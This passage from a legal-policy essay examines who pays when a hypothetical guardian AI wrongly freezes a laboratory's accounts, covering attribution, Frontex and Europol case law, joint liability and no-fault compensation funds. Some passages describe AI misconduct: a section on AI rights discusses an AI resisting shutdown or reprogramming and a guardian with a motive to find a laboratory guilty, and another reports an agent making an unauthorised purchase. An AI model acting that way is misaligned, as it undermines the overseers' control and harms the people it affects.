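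An organisation is responsible for the acts of its organs and agents, and an agent can be any person or "entity" that it has charged with one of its functions. A guardian AI could fit that definition. If a court refused to call software an agent, the guardian would be the operator's equipment, like a truck, and the freeze would still be the operator's act. The operator could not disown the freeze by proving that it had told the guardian to leave vaccine laboratories alone. Article 8 of the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of International Organizations* attributes an agent's act to the organisation even if the agent broke its instructions, as long as the agent acted in an official capacity and within the organisation's overall functions.

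Attribution is harder when a state lends its people to an organisation. Peacekeepers take orders from a UN commander, but their own government pays them, disciplines them and can call them home. Article 7 attributes a borrowed soldier's act to the organisation if the organisation exercises "effective control" over the act. The test is which body directed the act, and that may not be the one with the highest formal authority.

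The European Court of Human Rights used a different test, "ultimate authority and control", in *Behrami and Saramati* (2007). In March 2000 some boys in Kosovo found unexploded cluster bombs that NATO had dropped the year before. One went off, killing Gadaf Behrami and badly injuring his brother. Their father complained against France, whose troops were in charge of the area. The judges held that mine clearance was the UN mission's job, and they attributed the NATO-led force's acts to the UN because the Security Council had kept ultimate authority and control. The complaint failed because the UN has never joined the European Convention on Human Rights. The father could not sue the UN anywhere else either, because it was immune. The Commission's commentary on Article 7 criticised the court's reasoning, since ultimate control hardly implies any part in the act.

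The Dutch Supreme Court applied the Commission's test in 2013, in a case brought by Hasan Nuhanović, an interpreter for the UN at Srebrenica. Dutch peacekeepers had made his father and brother leave the UN compound, and Bosnian Serb forces killed both men. The Netherlands argued that the peacekeepers' acts were attributable to the UN. The court found that the Dutch government had taken part in the decisions about the evacuation and so had effective control. It also accepted that one act can be attributed to both a state and an organisation, so the UN's immunity did not protect the Netherlands.

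A state could also build a guardian and lend it to an international organisation. The guardian might freeze an account a millisecond after reading a report, before anyone in either body knew about it, and both could then deny having effective control. A treaty could prevent this by attributing every act of the guardian to its operator, whether or not anyone was in control at the time.

### Bodies that only helped

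The health ministry supplied the false report but did not carry out the freeze. Under the 2011 Articles, a state that helps an organisation commit a wrongful act is responsible for its help only if it knew the circumstances, and an honest ministry would not have known that its report was false. The laboratory could try to show that the ministry carelessly broke a separate duty, but a foreign state is usually immune from such claims in other countries' courts.

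In 2002 Canadian police gave American officials inaccurate information about Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer, including a description of him as an Islamic extremist. The Americans detained him while he was changing planes in New York and sent him to Syria, where jailers tortured him. A Canadian inquiry cleared him in 2006, and Canada apologised and paid him C$10.5 million. The United States, which had acted on the information, paid him nothing, and American courts dismissed his lawsuit without deciding whether the officials who deported him had acted lawfully. Arar might have received nothing from any government if the police who supplied the information had not been from his own country.

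States that only pay for a guardian or equip it would be even harder to hold responsible. *Time to ring the Bell* (Carlier and Frasca, 2026) describes a complaint to the European Court of Human Rights over Italy's support for the Libyan coast guard, which intercepts migrants at sea and returns them to Libya. The court declared the complaint inadmissible. It held that money, equipment and operational support did not bring the migrants within Italy's jurisdiction, because Italy had neither effective control nor direct command of the operation.

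The developer is a private company, so the 2011 Articles do not apply to it, and the laboratory would have to rely on national law. New EU rules on defective products cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But they compensate only human beings, mainly for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a firm that has lost a contract cannot use them.

### The family that Frontex helped to deport

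Frontex, the EU's border agency, almost always works alongside national authorities, which makes it easy for either to blame the other. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Joint return operations* (2025) summarises the case of a Syrian Kurdish couple and their four children, who reached the Greek island of Milos on 9 October 2016 and said they wanted asylum. A few days later, Greece and Frontex flew them to Türkiye. The family feared Türkiye would send them back to Syria, so they fled to Iraq. They later sued Frontex for their expenses and distress, in *WS and Others v. Frontex*.

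The EU's General Court dismissed the claim in September 2023. It reasoned that Frontex could not have caused the harm, because only Greece could decide on asylum and order people to leave, while Frontex provided technical and operational support. The judges did not find out whether Greece had ever issued a decision to return this family. In *Responsibility in Joint Returns after WS and Others v Frontex*, Fink and Rijpma (2023) objected that the court had let an "active by-stander" escape responsibility.

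On 18 December 2025, the Court of Justice set most of that judgment aside. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2025) starts from the rule that a joint return flight may carry only people who have received a written, enforceable return decision. Frontex may not judge whether such a decision is right, but it has to check that one exists. Frontex replied that it was entitled to trust Greece's documents, but Greece had sent it only a list of people who had not applied for asylum, and a person can be on that list without a return decision.

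The General Court had also treated Greece as solely responsible for anything that happened on the flight. The Court of Justice agreed that the host state is responsible for the border teams working under its instructions, but Frontex has its own duty to monitor respect for fundamental rights during the operation. If Frontex neglected that duty and so contributed to the harm, both it and the host state could be liable.

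The General Court had treated the family's flight to Iraq as their own choice, which would have left them to bear the costs. The Court of Justice held that a later choice does not break the causal link if it was a reasonable response to the situation, even if other responses were possible. It contrasted refugees with experienced businesses, from which courts may expect entirely rational decisions. It also held that paying a lawyer to help with a complaint to Frontex need not always count as the complainant's own choice.

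The family has not won yet. The Court of Justice expressly said that a failure to check would not by itself prove that Frontex had caused the damage. If Greece had issued proper decisions, or would have done so as soon as Frontex asked, the claim could still fail on causation.

By the same reasoning, the operator could not blame everything on the health ministry. It would at least have to check that the ministry had sent the kind of evidence that could justify a freeze, such as a shipping record that named the virus. A superintelligent guardian should probably have to do more, because it could compare the record with the laboratory's orders in seconds. The passage on later choices is less helpful. If the laboratory panicked on day 3 and sold its equipment at half price, a court might blame it for that loss, though the court would be more lenient with a frightened director who gave up a lease.

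### Proof in the *Hamoudi* case

On the same day, the Court of Justice ruled on the claim of Alaa Hamoudi, a Syrian who says he landed on the Greek island of Samos with 21 other people in April 2020. He says police took their phones, drove them to the beach and forced them back out to sea while a Frontex surveillance plane flew overhead. The General Court had dismissed his claim because he could not prove conclusively that he was there. It had not acted on his request for documents that Frontex held.

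The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Action for damages brought against Frontex in a case of pushback* (2025) explains why this was wrong. People whose phones the police have just confiscated can hardly collect evidence, while Frontex gathers data on its operations and probably has some. Demanding conclusive proof could therefore give the agency "de facto immunity". A claimant needs only prima facie evidence, meaning evidence detailed and consistent enough to be believed unless somebody rebuts it. The General Court must then investigate and obtain the relevant information from Frontex.

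Hamoudi met this standard with his own statement and a press article about the incident. *Restoring the Equality of Arms in Pushback Litigation* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) points out that it is unclear whether his statement would have been enough without the press article. The piece was written by front-LEX staff, who had no reason to play down the victory because their organisation represented him.

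This approach would help the laboratory obtain the guardian's logs. The laboratory could produce the bank's notice of the freeze and an inspector's report on its freezers, and the tribunal would then have to ask the operator for the rest. The logs might be the laboratory's only way to learn that a health ministry was involved.

Both Frontex cases went back to the General Court for new decisions. It had issued neither when Carlier and Frasca reviewed the rulings on 29 April 2026, more than nine years after the family's flight to Türkiye. Verfassungsblog's *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2026) calls the judgments a great success but says they mostly restate basic principles of EU law. It finds it alarming that people were unsure whether the court would uphold those principles.

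### When nobody knows which body did it

The rule for Europol, the EU's police agency, is much more favorable to claimants. After the journalist Ján Kuciak and his fiancée were murdered in 2018, Slovak police asked Europol to extract data from mobile phones linked to the businessman Marian Kočner. Slovak newspapers later printed intimate messages between Kočner and his girlfriend. Both Europol and the Slovak authorities had held the data, and Kočner could not show which of them had leaked it. The General Court rejected his claim against Europol in 2021.

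In *Kočner v. Europol* (2024), the Court of Justice held that Kočner did not have to show which body had leaked his data. He had to prove only that somebody had unlawfully disclosed it in the course of cooperation between Europol and a member state. The EU regulation on Europol makes the agency and the member state jointly and severally liable for mishandling personal data while they work together. A claimant can demand the whole sum from either one, and whichever pays can then try to recover a share from the other. The rule made Kočner's case easier to win, but he received only €2,000 of the €50,000 he had sought over the leak.

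The Syrian family asked for the same treatment in *WS*, but the Court of Justice refused to consider the point because they had not raised it in the General Court. The court also described joint liability as an exception to the ordinary principles of EU liability. Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advised the court, had drawn on *Kočner* to argue that Frontex can be liable for damage for which a member state is also liable. Carlier and Frasca nevertheless think it highly likely that the courts will hold Frontex and Greece liable only for separate shares, perhaps in separate proceedings.

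In *Kočner* one unknown body had probably leaked the data, whereas Frontex and Greece each had a known role. The laboratory could face either problem. If the guardian's logs have disappeared, nobody may be able to tell whether the ministry sent a false report or the guardian misread a true one. If the logs survive, the tribunal may find from them that the ministry, the developer and the operator were all at fault, and it then has to decide how much each should pay.

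### Joint liability or fixed shares

Suppose a tribunal finds the operator 50% responsible, the health ministry's state 30% and the developer 20%. The laboratory's loss is €1.8 million. The state is immune from suit, and the developer has gone out of business.

| | Fixed shares | Joint liability |
|---|---|---|
| Operator pays | €900,000 | €1.8 million |
| Ministry's state pays | Nothing | Nothing |
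| Developer pays | Nothing | Nothing |
| Laboratory still out of pocket by | €900,000 | Nothing |

Either the operator or the laboratory has to bear the €900,000 that the state and the developer do not pay. The operator chose the developer and decided which ministries the guardian could rely on, and it could have asked both for guarantees in advance. The laboratory had no say in these decisions, so it is fairer for the operator to carry the risk. Fixed shares would also force the laboratory to fight up to three cases, and the courts might set different percentages in each.

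Joint liability can be harsh on a defendant who did little wrong. If the laboratory could collect its whole loss from a government that bore 5% of the blame, governments might stop telling the guardian about suspicious shipments, which would make everyone less safe. Many American states have compromised by holding a defendant liable for the whole loss only if its share of the fault is above a threshold, often 50%.

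International law has not settled whether each responsible body owes full compensation or only a share. Article 48 of the 2011 Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations lets an injured party pursue every state or organisation responsible for the same wrongful act. The injured party cannot collect more than its loss, and a body that pays may seek contributions from the others. The article does not clearly make each body liable for the whole loss. In its 2022 judgment on Uganda's invasion of the Congo, the International Court of Justice said that one of several wrongdoers may sometimes have to repair all of the damage, but that in other situations responsibility should be divided among them.

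An earlier case suggests how joint liability can work between governments. Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly administered the Pacific island of Nauru before its independence in 1968, and phosphate mining left much of it unusable. Nauru sued only Australia, and in 1992 the court allowed this without deciding whether Australia would owe the full amount. Australia settled the following year for A$107 million, and the other two governments later agreed to contribute A$12 million each without Nauru having to pursue them.

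Under the 1972 convention on damage caused by space objects, states that launch a satellite together are jointly and severally liable. They may agree on how to divide the compensation among themselves, but no such agreement can reduce the victim's right to claim the full amount from any one of them.

For a guardian, it makes sense for the operator alone to owe the laboratory the whole €1.8 million, and for the ministry and the developer to owe the operator their shares. The laboratory would need to bring only one case, and the operator, which has the logs, would handle any dispute over percentages. A state that sent an honest but mistaken report would know that it could not owe more than its own share.

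### Why the member states do not automatically pay

This arrangement works only if the operator has money. If the operator is an international organisation with no funds, the laboratory will turn to the organisation's thirty member states.

Creditors of the International Tin Council tried that in the 1980s. The council, based in London, was made up of 23 states, including the United Kingdom, and the European Economic Community. It tried to keep the price of tin steady by buying when the price fell and selling when it rose. As the price kept falling, the council went on buying with borrowed money. On 24 October 1985 it announced that it could not pay its debts of hundreds of millions of pounds. The London Metal Exchange suspended tin trading until 1989.

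Banks and metal brokers sued the member governments. They argued that the council was only a name for its members acting together, that it had traded as their agent, or that international law made members liable for an organisation's unpaid debts. The House of Lords rejected all three arguments in October 1989. British law had given the council the legal capacities of a company, so the contracts were the council's own, and the judges found no convincing evidence of such a rule in international law. The governments settled in 1990 for £182.5 million, a fraction of the claims, without admitting liability.

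There are sensible reasons for the rule. A state that might have to cover all of an organisation's debts would want to approve every decision it made, and smaller states might not dare to join. Lenders also know whom they are dealing with. A broker who worried about the Tin Council's finances could have asked Britain for a guarantee, charged more or sold his tin to someone else.

Unlike a lender, the vaccine laboratory had no chance to bargain beforehand. The case for protecting member states from claims by people the guardian harms is therefore much weaker than the case for protecting them from claims by its lenders, though the law generally does not distinguish between the two.

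Article 62 of the 2011 Articles contains two exceptions. A member state is responsible if it has accepted responsibility towards the injured party, or if it has led that party to rely on its responsibility. Even then, its responsibility is presumed to come after the organisation's own. The exception for reliance would not help the laboratory, which did not rely on the states. But the states could accept responsibility in the guardian's treaty by promising to pay the tribunal's awards from their own treasuries. Without such a promise, Article 40 requires them only to take the measures that the organisation's own rules require to keep it able to pay, and those rules may require very little.

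### Whether the AI could owe the money

The guardian made the decision, but it is the only participant nobody has sued yet. Under present law it could not owe the laboratory anything, because an AI system is property and owns nothing.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes letting AI systems that can pursue long-term plans at least as well as humans make contracts, hold property and bring claims for harm done to them, as companies already can. The aim is to prevent a violent conflict. A company that owns an AI with the wrong goals will want to switch it off or reprogram it, which gives the AI reason to resist. Each side does best by striking first, even though both would be better off at peace. Threatening the AI with legal penalties adds little because it already expects to be switched off or reprogrammed. But if it can own property and trade, it can gain more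 from years of exchange with humans than from a fight.

Salib and Goldstein treat these private law rights as a prerequisite for a possible further step, placing legal duties on AI systems. One natural duty would be to pay compensation. An AI with property can lose it in a lawsuit, and the laboratory could collect its €1.8 million without proving which engineer or official had been careless. In 2017, the European Parliament similarly asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause.

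In 2017, Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued that legal personality for AI would let humans hide behind it, and they used the Tin Council as a warning. More than 150 experts in robotics, law and other fields signed an open letter against the idea the next year. A company could give a guardian €100,000 of its own, let it run up millions in compensation, and tell the victims that the guardian was bankrupt. Those victims would have less leverage than the tin brokers, who could embarrass the governments behind the council.

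A defender could reply that ordinary companies create the same danger, and that lawmakers could limit it for an AI as they do for companies, by requiring insurance or minimum capital. But the capital would have to come from the operator or from fees people paid for the guardian's protection, and an operator can put that money in a deposit for victims without making the guardian a person.

Salib and Goldstein's argument also fits a guardian less well than it fits the AI systems they have in mind. They are concerned with AI that wants things humans do not want it to have, and property gives such a system something to lose. A guardian that cares only about preventing catastrophes would not mind losing €1.8 million unless it planned to spend the money on preventing them. In that case, owning the money would give it a reason to find the laboratory guilty to avoid paying, and it would also be the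 main source of evidence on whether the laboratory was innocent.

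## Funds that pay without proof of fault

A laboratory with claims against an operator, a health ministry and a bankrupt developer could spend years finding out which of them has to pay. A no-fault fund avoids most of that dispute by paying people harmed in a defined way, whether or not anyone was to blame.

Anyone who designs such a fund has to decide who qualifies, what link a claimant must show between the harm and its supposed cause, how much the fund pays, who finances it, and whether people who take the money give up the right to sue. "No-fault" means only that claimants don't have to prove fault; they may still have to prove many other things, as three existing funds show.

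| | US vaccine programme | COVAX vaccine programme | Oil spill funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | People injured by a listed vaccine | People left with a permanent impairment, and heirs of the dead | Anyone with pollution damage from a tanker in a member state |
| Link to the harm | Presumed for listed injuries, otherwise proved | Judged by a medical panel | Proved, and reasonably close to the spill |
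| Amount | Individual losses, with some caps | Lump sum set by a formula | Proven loss, with a cap for each spill |
| Who pays | A tax on each dose | Donors, through a charge on each dose | The shipowner, then oil importers |
| Right to sue | The claimant chooses after seeing the award | Ends when the claimant accepts payment | Remains, mainly against the shipowner |

### The American vaccine programme

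In the early 1980s, many American parents sued over the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Manufacturers began to leave the market, and by 1984 only one company in the United States still made the vaccine. Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986 to keep vaccines available and to compensate people injured by them.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) describes the Vaccine Injury Table, which lists the injuries associated with each of 16 vaccines and the period in which each injury must appear. If a claimant's injury is on the table and began within that period, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it, and the government has to prove another cause to avoid paying. Someone with an unlisted injury has to show that the vaccine more likely than not caused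 it, which requires a medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing.

A guardian's operator could draw up a similar table of mistakes. One entry might create a presumption that a freeze was mistaken if an independent inspector found nothing dangerous on the premises within 30 days. The vaccine laboratory would qualify without explaining what had gone wrong inside the guardian, though the operator could still defeat the claim with evidence of a real plot. An entry for anyone prosecutors had not charged within a year would be much riskier, because many plotters would qualify too.

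Court officers called special masters decide the vaccine claims. *Data & Statistics* (2026), from HRSA, the federal health agency that administers the programme, counts 26,670 decisions from the programme's start to 1 August 2026. Claimants won almost exactly half of them, and the programme has paid out about $5.6 billion. The overall success rate understates how claimants do today, because more than 4,300 of the dismissals came in 2011 and 2012, when the court cleared a backlog of claims that vaccines had caused autism and found no credible evidence for them. In the 2025 fiscal year, 80% of decided claims succeeded.

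About 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. Settling lets both sides avoid the risk of losing, so the programme often pays for harm that the vaccine may not have caused. These settlements provide little satisfaction beyond the money because they don't establish what caused the harm. If the laboratory's director were compensated on these terms, he could still have no finding in his favour to show his bank.

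The programme is slow, though Congress designed it as a short cut. HRSA puts the average wait at two to three years, and a claimant may withdraw and sue if there is no decision after 240 days. The law allows only eight special masters. They received 803 claims in 2015 and 1,301 in 2025, and had more than 3,400 waiting at the end of that year. Claimants still use lawyers. The fund pays the lawyers' reasonable fees, even in an unsuccessful case if the claimant had good grounds for bringing it, and forbids them to take a share of the award. In 2025 the fund paid out $207 million, of which about $64 million went on legal fees and costs.

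The US federal vaccine injury programme pays $250,000 to the family of someone killed by a vaccine, and it caps awards for pain and suffering at the same amount. According to KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), a review by a health policy research group, the limit has not changed since the programme began in 1988. It would need to be about $700,000 now to have kept up with inflation. The programme's trust fund held $4.66 billion in September 2025, so a shortage of money is unlikely to be the reason. Raising the limit takes an act of Congress, and several bills to do so have failed.

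After the decision, a claimant can accept the award or refuse it and sue the manufacturer. The law limits such lawsuits and generally bars claims over unavoidable side effects, which makes suing less attractive. Having the choice is still fairer than the rule in the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund, where families gave up their right to sue the airlines when they filed a claim, before they knew what they would receive.

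A second American fund, which covers vaccines and drugs used in public health emergencies, has paid few claimants even though they don't have to prove fault. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) records 14,760 claims by 1 June 2026, most of them about Covid vaccines. Officials had decided 8,004 claims and found 149 of those eligible, less than 2%. Only 90 people had been paid. According to KFF, the programme has no judges, doesn't cover lawyers' fees and allows no appeal to a court. It also requires stronger evidence that the product caused the injury, and has no injury table for Covid vaccines. About three quarters of its payments up to early 2026 were for less than $10,000.

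Neither programme requires claimants to prove fault. The fund with presumptions and independent judges pays four claimants in five, while the emergency programme, whose own department reviews claims internally, rejects nearly all of them. The claims differ, since many people blamed Covid vaccines for illnesses they would have had anyway, but this can't fully explain the gap because some claims are refused for missing medical records. An operator could therefore announce a no-fault fund and still pay almost nobody if it copied the emergency programme's design.

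### The formula for COVAX vaccines

COVAX was the international effort to supply Covid vaccines to poorer countries. Manufacturers wanted protection from lawsuits before they shipped anything, and most of the 92 countries that qualified for donated doses had no compensation fund of their own. The World Health Organization therefore set up a single programme for all 92.

According to WHO's *COVAX No-Fault Compensation Program*, the scheme paid only for serious reactions that resulted in permanent impairment or death, after a dose received through COVAX by 30 June 2023, so someone who recovered after a month in intensive care did not qualify. A panel of nurses reviewed each claim, and a panel of nurses and physicians heard appeals. Gavi, the vaccine alliance that helped run COVAX, adds in *The COVAX No Fault Compensation Programme* that the company administering the scheme appointed both panels.

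Those who succeeded received a lump sum:

payment = national income per person × 12 × a factor for the severity of the harm

A factor of 1 pays $12,000 in a country where income per person is $1,000 a year, and $60,000 for the same injury where it is $5,000. Claimants don't have to prove their earnings, which is the part of the calculation that courts find hardest, and a surgeon receives the same as a street trader in the same town. But the sum doesn't fit anyone's losses exactly. The University of Oxford's *COVAX (WHO) Covid Vaccine NFCS* points out that the payment does not separate economic from other losses and includes nothing specifically for dependants, so a parent of five gets no more than a single person.

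A guardian's fund could use a similar formula for firms, multiplying normal daily running costs by the number of days frozen and a severity factor. At a factor of 1, the laboratory would receive its €600,000 in running costs. A factor of 3 would happen to match its full loss of €1.8 million. But the fund could not choose 3 over 1 without examining the lost contract, and the formula was meant to avoid that inquiry.

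### Oil spills and the fund behind the shipowner

When the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, no international rules settled who should pay for the damage. Governments agreed on two treaties over the next four years and replaced them with stronger versions in 1992.

The shipowner pays first. It is strictly liable, so it owes compensation even if it took all reasonable care, with a few exceptions such as acts of war. In return, the treaty caps the amount according to the ship's size, and the owner of a large tanker must carry insurance up to that cap. If the damage exceeds the cap, or the owner cannot pay, an international fund makes up the difference. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year finance the fund, so the trade that gains from shipping oil pays for the worst spills.

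The two layers together pay up to roughly $280 million for one spill (203 million special drawing rights, a unit of account used by the International Monetary Fund). A supplementary fund raises the limit to about $1 billion (750 million special drawing rights) in countries that have joined it.

These funds cover indirect losses unusually well. A fisherman who cannot fish may claim, and so may the owner of a seaside hotel whose guests cancel, even if no oil touched their property. They must show that their business depended closely enough on the polluted coast. The laboratory's unpaid suppliers would have a similar claim.

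The weakness of the oil spill fund is that it caps the total paid for each spill. The *Prestige* broke up off the Spanish coast in 2002, before the supplementary fund existed, and the likely claims were so far above the limit that the fund at first paid only 15% of each established loss. A guardian could cause the same kind of shortfall with one faulty update. If the update wrongly froze 10,000 laboratories, a limit of €1 billion would cover about 17% of their €6 billion in running costs and none of their other losses. Each victim's payment would then depend on how many others the same update had harmed.

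New Zealand has gone further than any of these schemes. Since 1974 it has covered almost everyone injured in an accident, whatever the cause, and has barred most lawsuits for the same injuries. The scheme pays for treatment and normally 80% of lost earnings, using money from employers, workers, motorists and general taxation. It would cover a technician injured when a guardian's drone knocked them off a ladder, but it would not compensate the laboratory for a lost contract, because that is not a personal injury. Most no-fault schemes focus on physical injury, whereas a guardian's blocks and sanctions would mostly damage businesses, careers and reputations.

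### What Britain paid after the Horizon errors

A guardian's worst mistakes may look more like those of Horizon, the Post Office's faulty accounting software, which harmed thousands of people through the same error. The Post Office was plainly at fault, so the compensation schemes that followed were not strictly no-fault funds, but claimants did not have to prove that fault again. The remaining question was how much to pay for several thousand ruined livelihoods.

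A group of 555 victims sued the Post Office and settled in December 2019 for £57.75 million. Lawyers and the investors who had financed the case took about £46 million, leaving roughly £20,000 for each claimant. In 2020 the Post Office opened a scheme for people outside that group who had repaid shortfalls that never existed. The government later set up another for the 555, except those with convictions, and there were separate arrangements for people whose convictions had been overturned.

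At first these schemes mostly assessed each case individually. A claimant listed the harm Horizon had caused, such as repaid shortfalls, lost salary, a house sold in a hurry, bankruptcy or a breakdown. Some of these events had happened 20 years earlier. The Post Office had often kept the records when it suspended people, and accountants and doctors had to reconstruct the rest. The two sides then negotiated.

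In September 2023 the government introduced a fixed offer of £600,000 for anyone whose conviction had been overturned, and in 2024 it added one of £75,000 for people without convictions in the two main schemes. Those who had already settled for less could get a top-up to £75,000. Claimants could still ask for an individual assessment instead. By June 2025 the schemes had paid just over £1 billion to about 7,300 people.

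| | Fixed offer | Individual assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | £75,000, or £600,000 after a conviction | The assessed loss, sometimes several million pounds |
| Evidence | Proof that the person qualifies | Proof of each loss, often with expert reports |
| Speed | Usually weeks or months | Often years for a large claim |
| Who does badly | People with large losses who cannot wait | People with poor records or little energy left |

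The fixed offer is much faster, but how well it compensates people depends on their losses. Someone who had repaid £5,000 and suffered little else received £75,000, 15 times that sum, while someone who had lost £300,000 could take a quarter of it quickly or wait for the rest. Alan Bates, who led the group lawsuit, chose to wait. In May 2025 he said the government's latest offer was 49.2% of what he had claimed. He settled that November, 22 years after the Post Office ended his contract.

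The public inquiry into the scandal, led by the retired judge Wyn Williams, reported on compensation in July 2025. It found that the Post Office and its advisers had too often been needlessly adversarial in their first offers, and that this had lowered settlements. A low first offer is most effective against people who are old, ill or in debt, and many of these claimants were all three. It is more effective still when a fixed sum is also available, since accepting that sum ends the claim. The scheme for people with annulled convictions eased this pressure by paying them £200,000 at the start, before they had to choose.

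Fixed offers are unfair mostly because they pay some people too much, which is easier to forgive. They can also be cheap if the sum is low enough. Suppose a guardian wrongly freezes four firms, which lose €20,000, €80,000, €200,000 and €1.7 million, a total of €2 million. If the operator lets each firm choose between the average loss of €500,000 and an accurate assessment, three take the fixed sum, the largest asks for an assessment, and the bill is €3.2 million. If the fixed offer is €75,000, only the smallest firm takes it, and the bill is €2.055 million. The operator has then paid an extra €55,000 to avoid one assessment, which is poor value unless there are many small claims, as there usually are after a mass error. If a thousand suppliers had each lost about €20,000, hiring an accountant for each could easily cost more than a modest overpayment.

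The better course is to pay everyone the small sum immediately and let them keep it while they ask for more. The operator would subtract it from any larger award. The laboratory could meet its payroll in the first week, and the operator would lose the advantage of negotiating with somebody who is about to go bankrupt.

Through its Robodebt system, the Australian government used averaged yearly incomes to demand welfare repayments that people did not owe. After a class action, it refunded or cancelled about A$1.7 billion of debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million, after lawyers reopened the case with evidence from a royal commission.

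### Proposals for harm done by AI

The idea of a fund for AI dates from 1996, when the American lawyer Curtis Karnow proposed a "Turing Registry". It would test software agents, charge their developers premiums according to risk, and pay for damage involving a certified agent regardless of fault. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested compulsory insurance for robots, with a fund for damage the insurance did not cover, in the same resolution that raised electronic personhood. Two years later Jin Yoshikawa argued for universal no-fault insurance against personal injuries, to share the costs of AI across society.

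The recent proposal most relevant to a guardian AI concerns regulatory sandboxes, in which a government relaxes some rules so that companies can test new products under supervision. Tran, in *Who Foots the Bill?* (2025), argues that people harmed in these tests may be unable to sue anyone successfully. A company that followed the relaxed rules will say that it broke no rules. The system may be too opaque for anyone to show what went wrong, and the developer, the data supplier and the user may each have done their part properly. Tran proposes a state-backed fund, modelled on the vaccine programmes, to operate alongside existing liability.

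Tran's main argument for a fund is that the state has helped to create the risk. It designs the sandbox, supervises the tests and promotes the results as a public benefit, so it should share the cost when they hurt somebody. She also thinks that a fund would help small companies that could not survive one large claim, and would earn public trust because creating one means admitting in advance that some harm will occur. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran 2026), a later paper on harm across borders, raises a difficulty for her comparison with vaccination. Vaccination protects everyone, and it is less clear why taxpayers should underwrite a private technology that produces no such public good.

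A guardian would pass that test more easily than almost any other AI system. It would exist only to protect the public, and the states that authorised it would have approved the blocks and freezes that caused the harm. Tran's argument about small companies applies less well to guardians. A start-up with a new medical chatbot may deserve help with its risks, but an operator that can't afford to pay for its mistakes should probably not be running a guardian.

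Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares funds with other ways of dealing with harm by AI agents, which act for people with little supervision. In one of his examples, OpenAI's Operator bought a journalist $31.43 worth of eggs without permission, despite OpenAI's safeguards against unauthorized purchases. The "stick" is ordinary liability, which makes a company pay if a victim can prove a case. The "carrot" gives companies some immunity in return for audits or openness about their systems. The "net" is a no-fault fund with set payments for different kinds of harm.

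Haykel sees practical obstacles to such a fund. It has to know roughly how often harm occurs and what it costs before it can set its charges, and nobody had such figures for AI agents. If joining were voluntary, companies with safe products would stay out, and the fund would be left with companies whose products are dangerous. He suggests a national system for reporting incidents, trials in narrow areas such as AI that handles payments, and mixed designs that keep some liability. A fund could pay small claims and leave severe ones to the courts, as no-fault car insurance does in several American states. Or it could pay the victim immediately and recover the money from whoever was responsible, as the United States does after some oil spills.

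Past claims would give a fairly good estimate of how often a guardian got its facts wrong, but not of how often it stopped harmless people on a false prediction. A fund that based its charges on those claims would therefore appear to have plenty of money while leaving out most people in the hardest category, those stopped on false predictions.

The more promising of Haykel's two mixtures is to pay first and recover the money later. The fund would pay the laboratory. It would then seek repayment from the health ministry that sent the false report, as long as the states had agreed to such claims when they joined.

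### Whether funds pay too little and excuse too much

A company that knows a common pool will pay for its mistakes may spend less on avoiding them, and Haykel counts this among the main dangers of such a fund. Tran replies that deterring carelessness and repairing harm are separate aims, so a government can relieve a firm of part of the cost and still discipline it in other ways. Contributions can also rise with risk, as the American vaccine tax once did. FindLaw's *Summary of Current Issues in the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* lists an original rate of $4.56 a dose for vaccines with a whooping cough component. According to HRSA's *About the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*, the tax is now a flat 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents, so a vaccine's risk no longer affects the tax.

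The objection that a fund relieves operators of liability is strongest where the fund replaces lawsuits that work. An operator with immunity from suit has no liability to be relieved of. Requiring it to finance a fund itself could make it pay for its mistakes for the first time.

Low payment is the more serious complaint, and the record supports it. Inflation has eroded almost two thirds of the value of the American death payment, the COVAX formula ignores a family's actual losses, and the *Prestige* claimants were at first paid only 15% of their losses. Governments can easily let inflation erode a cap because nobody has to vote for the reduction. An operator could avoid this by tying every limit to prices from the first day and by requiring, in the fund's rules, higher payments whenever the reserve is full. Even a mediocre fund would have done better than the courts did for the Iranian companies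 and most of the others wrongly placed on sanctions lists. It would also give victims a right to payment, which the UN's trust fund in Haiti did not.

One objection to no-fault funds is that claimants must still prove cause. This is a fair objection for vaccines, because people also fall ill for other reasons and doctors often can't tell which illnesses the vaccine caused. Tran accepts that her scheme would also need some causal link to an AI system. With a guardian AI, most of this difficulty disappears because the bank has a dated instruction showing who froze the accounts.

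Unlike a child with a listed vaccine injury, who does not have to show that she was healthy and deserving, a laboratory claiming from a guardian AI's fund would have to show that it was not making a weapon. The main dispute would therefore be over innocence rather than cause. A table of presumed mistakes would settle that dispute for firms whose freezers an inspector can open, but it would do little for a researcher whom the guardian stopped because of his angry messages. To compensate him, the fund would need a shared pool for people who were not convicted, which would pay each of them only part of their loss.

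### The laboratory in a capped fund

Suppose the guardian's fund presumes a mistake when an inspector finds nothing, pays each firm's proven losses up to €1 million, and adds a fixed €50,000 for anyone the guardian has wrongly named in public. It decides claims within 60 days, and a firm that accepts the money cannot sue.

The laboratory lost €1.8 million, so it receives €1 million and stays €800,000 short. The director receives €50,000.

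Now suppose the laboratory could sue the operator instead. The case would take four years and cost €200,000 in legal fees that the laboratory would not get back. If it won, the court would award the full €1.8 million, with enough interest to make up for the delay.

| | Capped fund | Lawsuit won | Lawsuit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, after costs | €1 million | €1.6 million | −€200,000 |
| Time | 60 days | Four years | Four years |
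| Has to prove fault | No | Usually | Usually |
| Formal finding of a mistake | Only if the rules provide for one | Usually | No |

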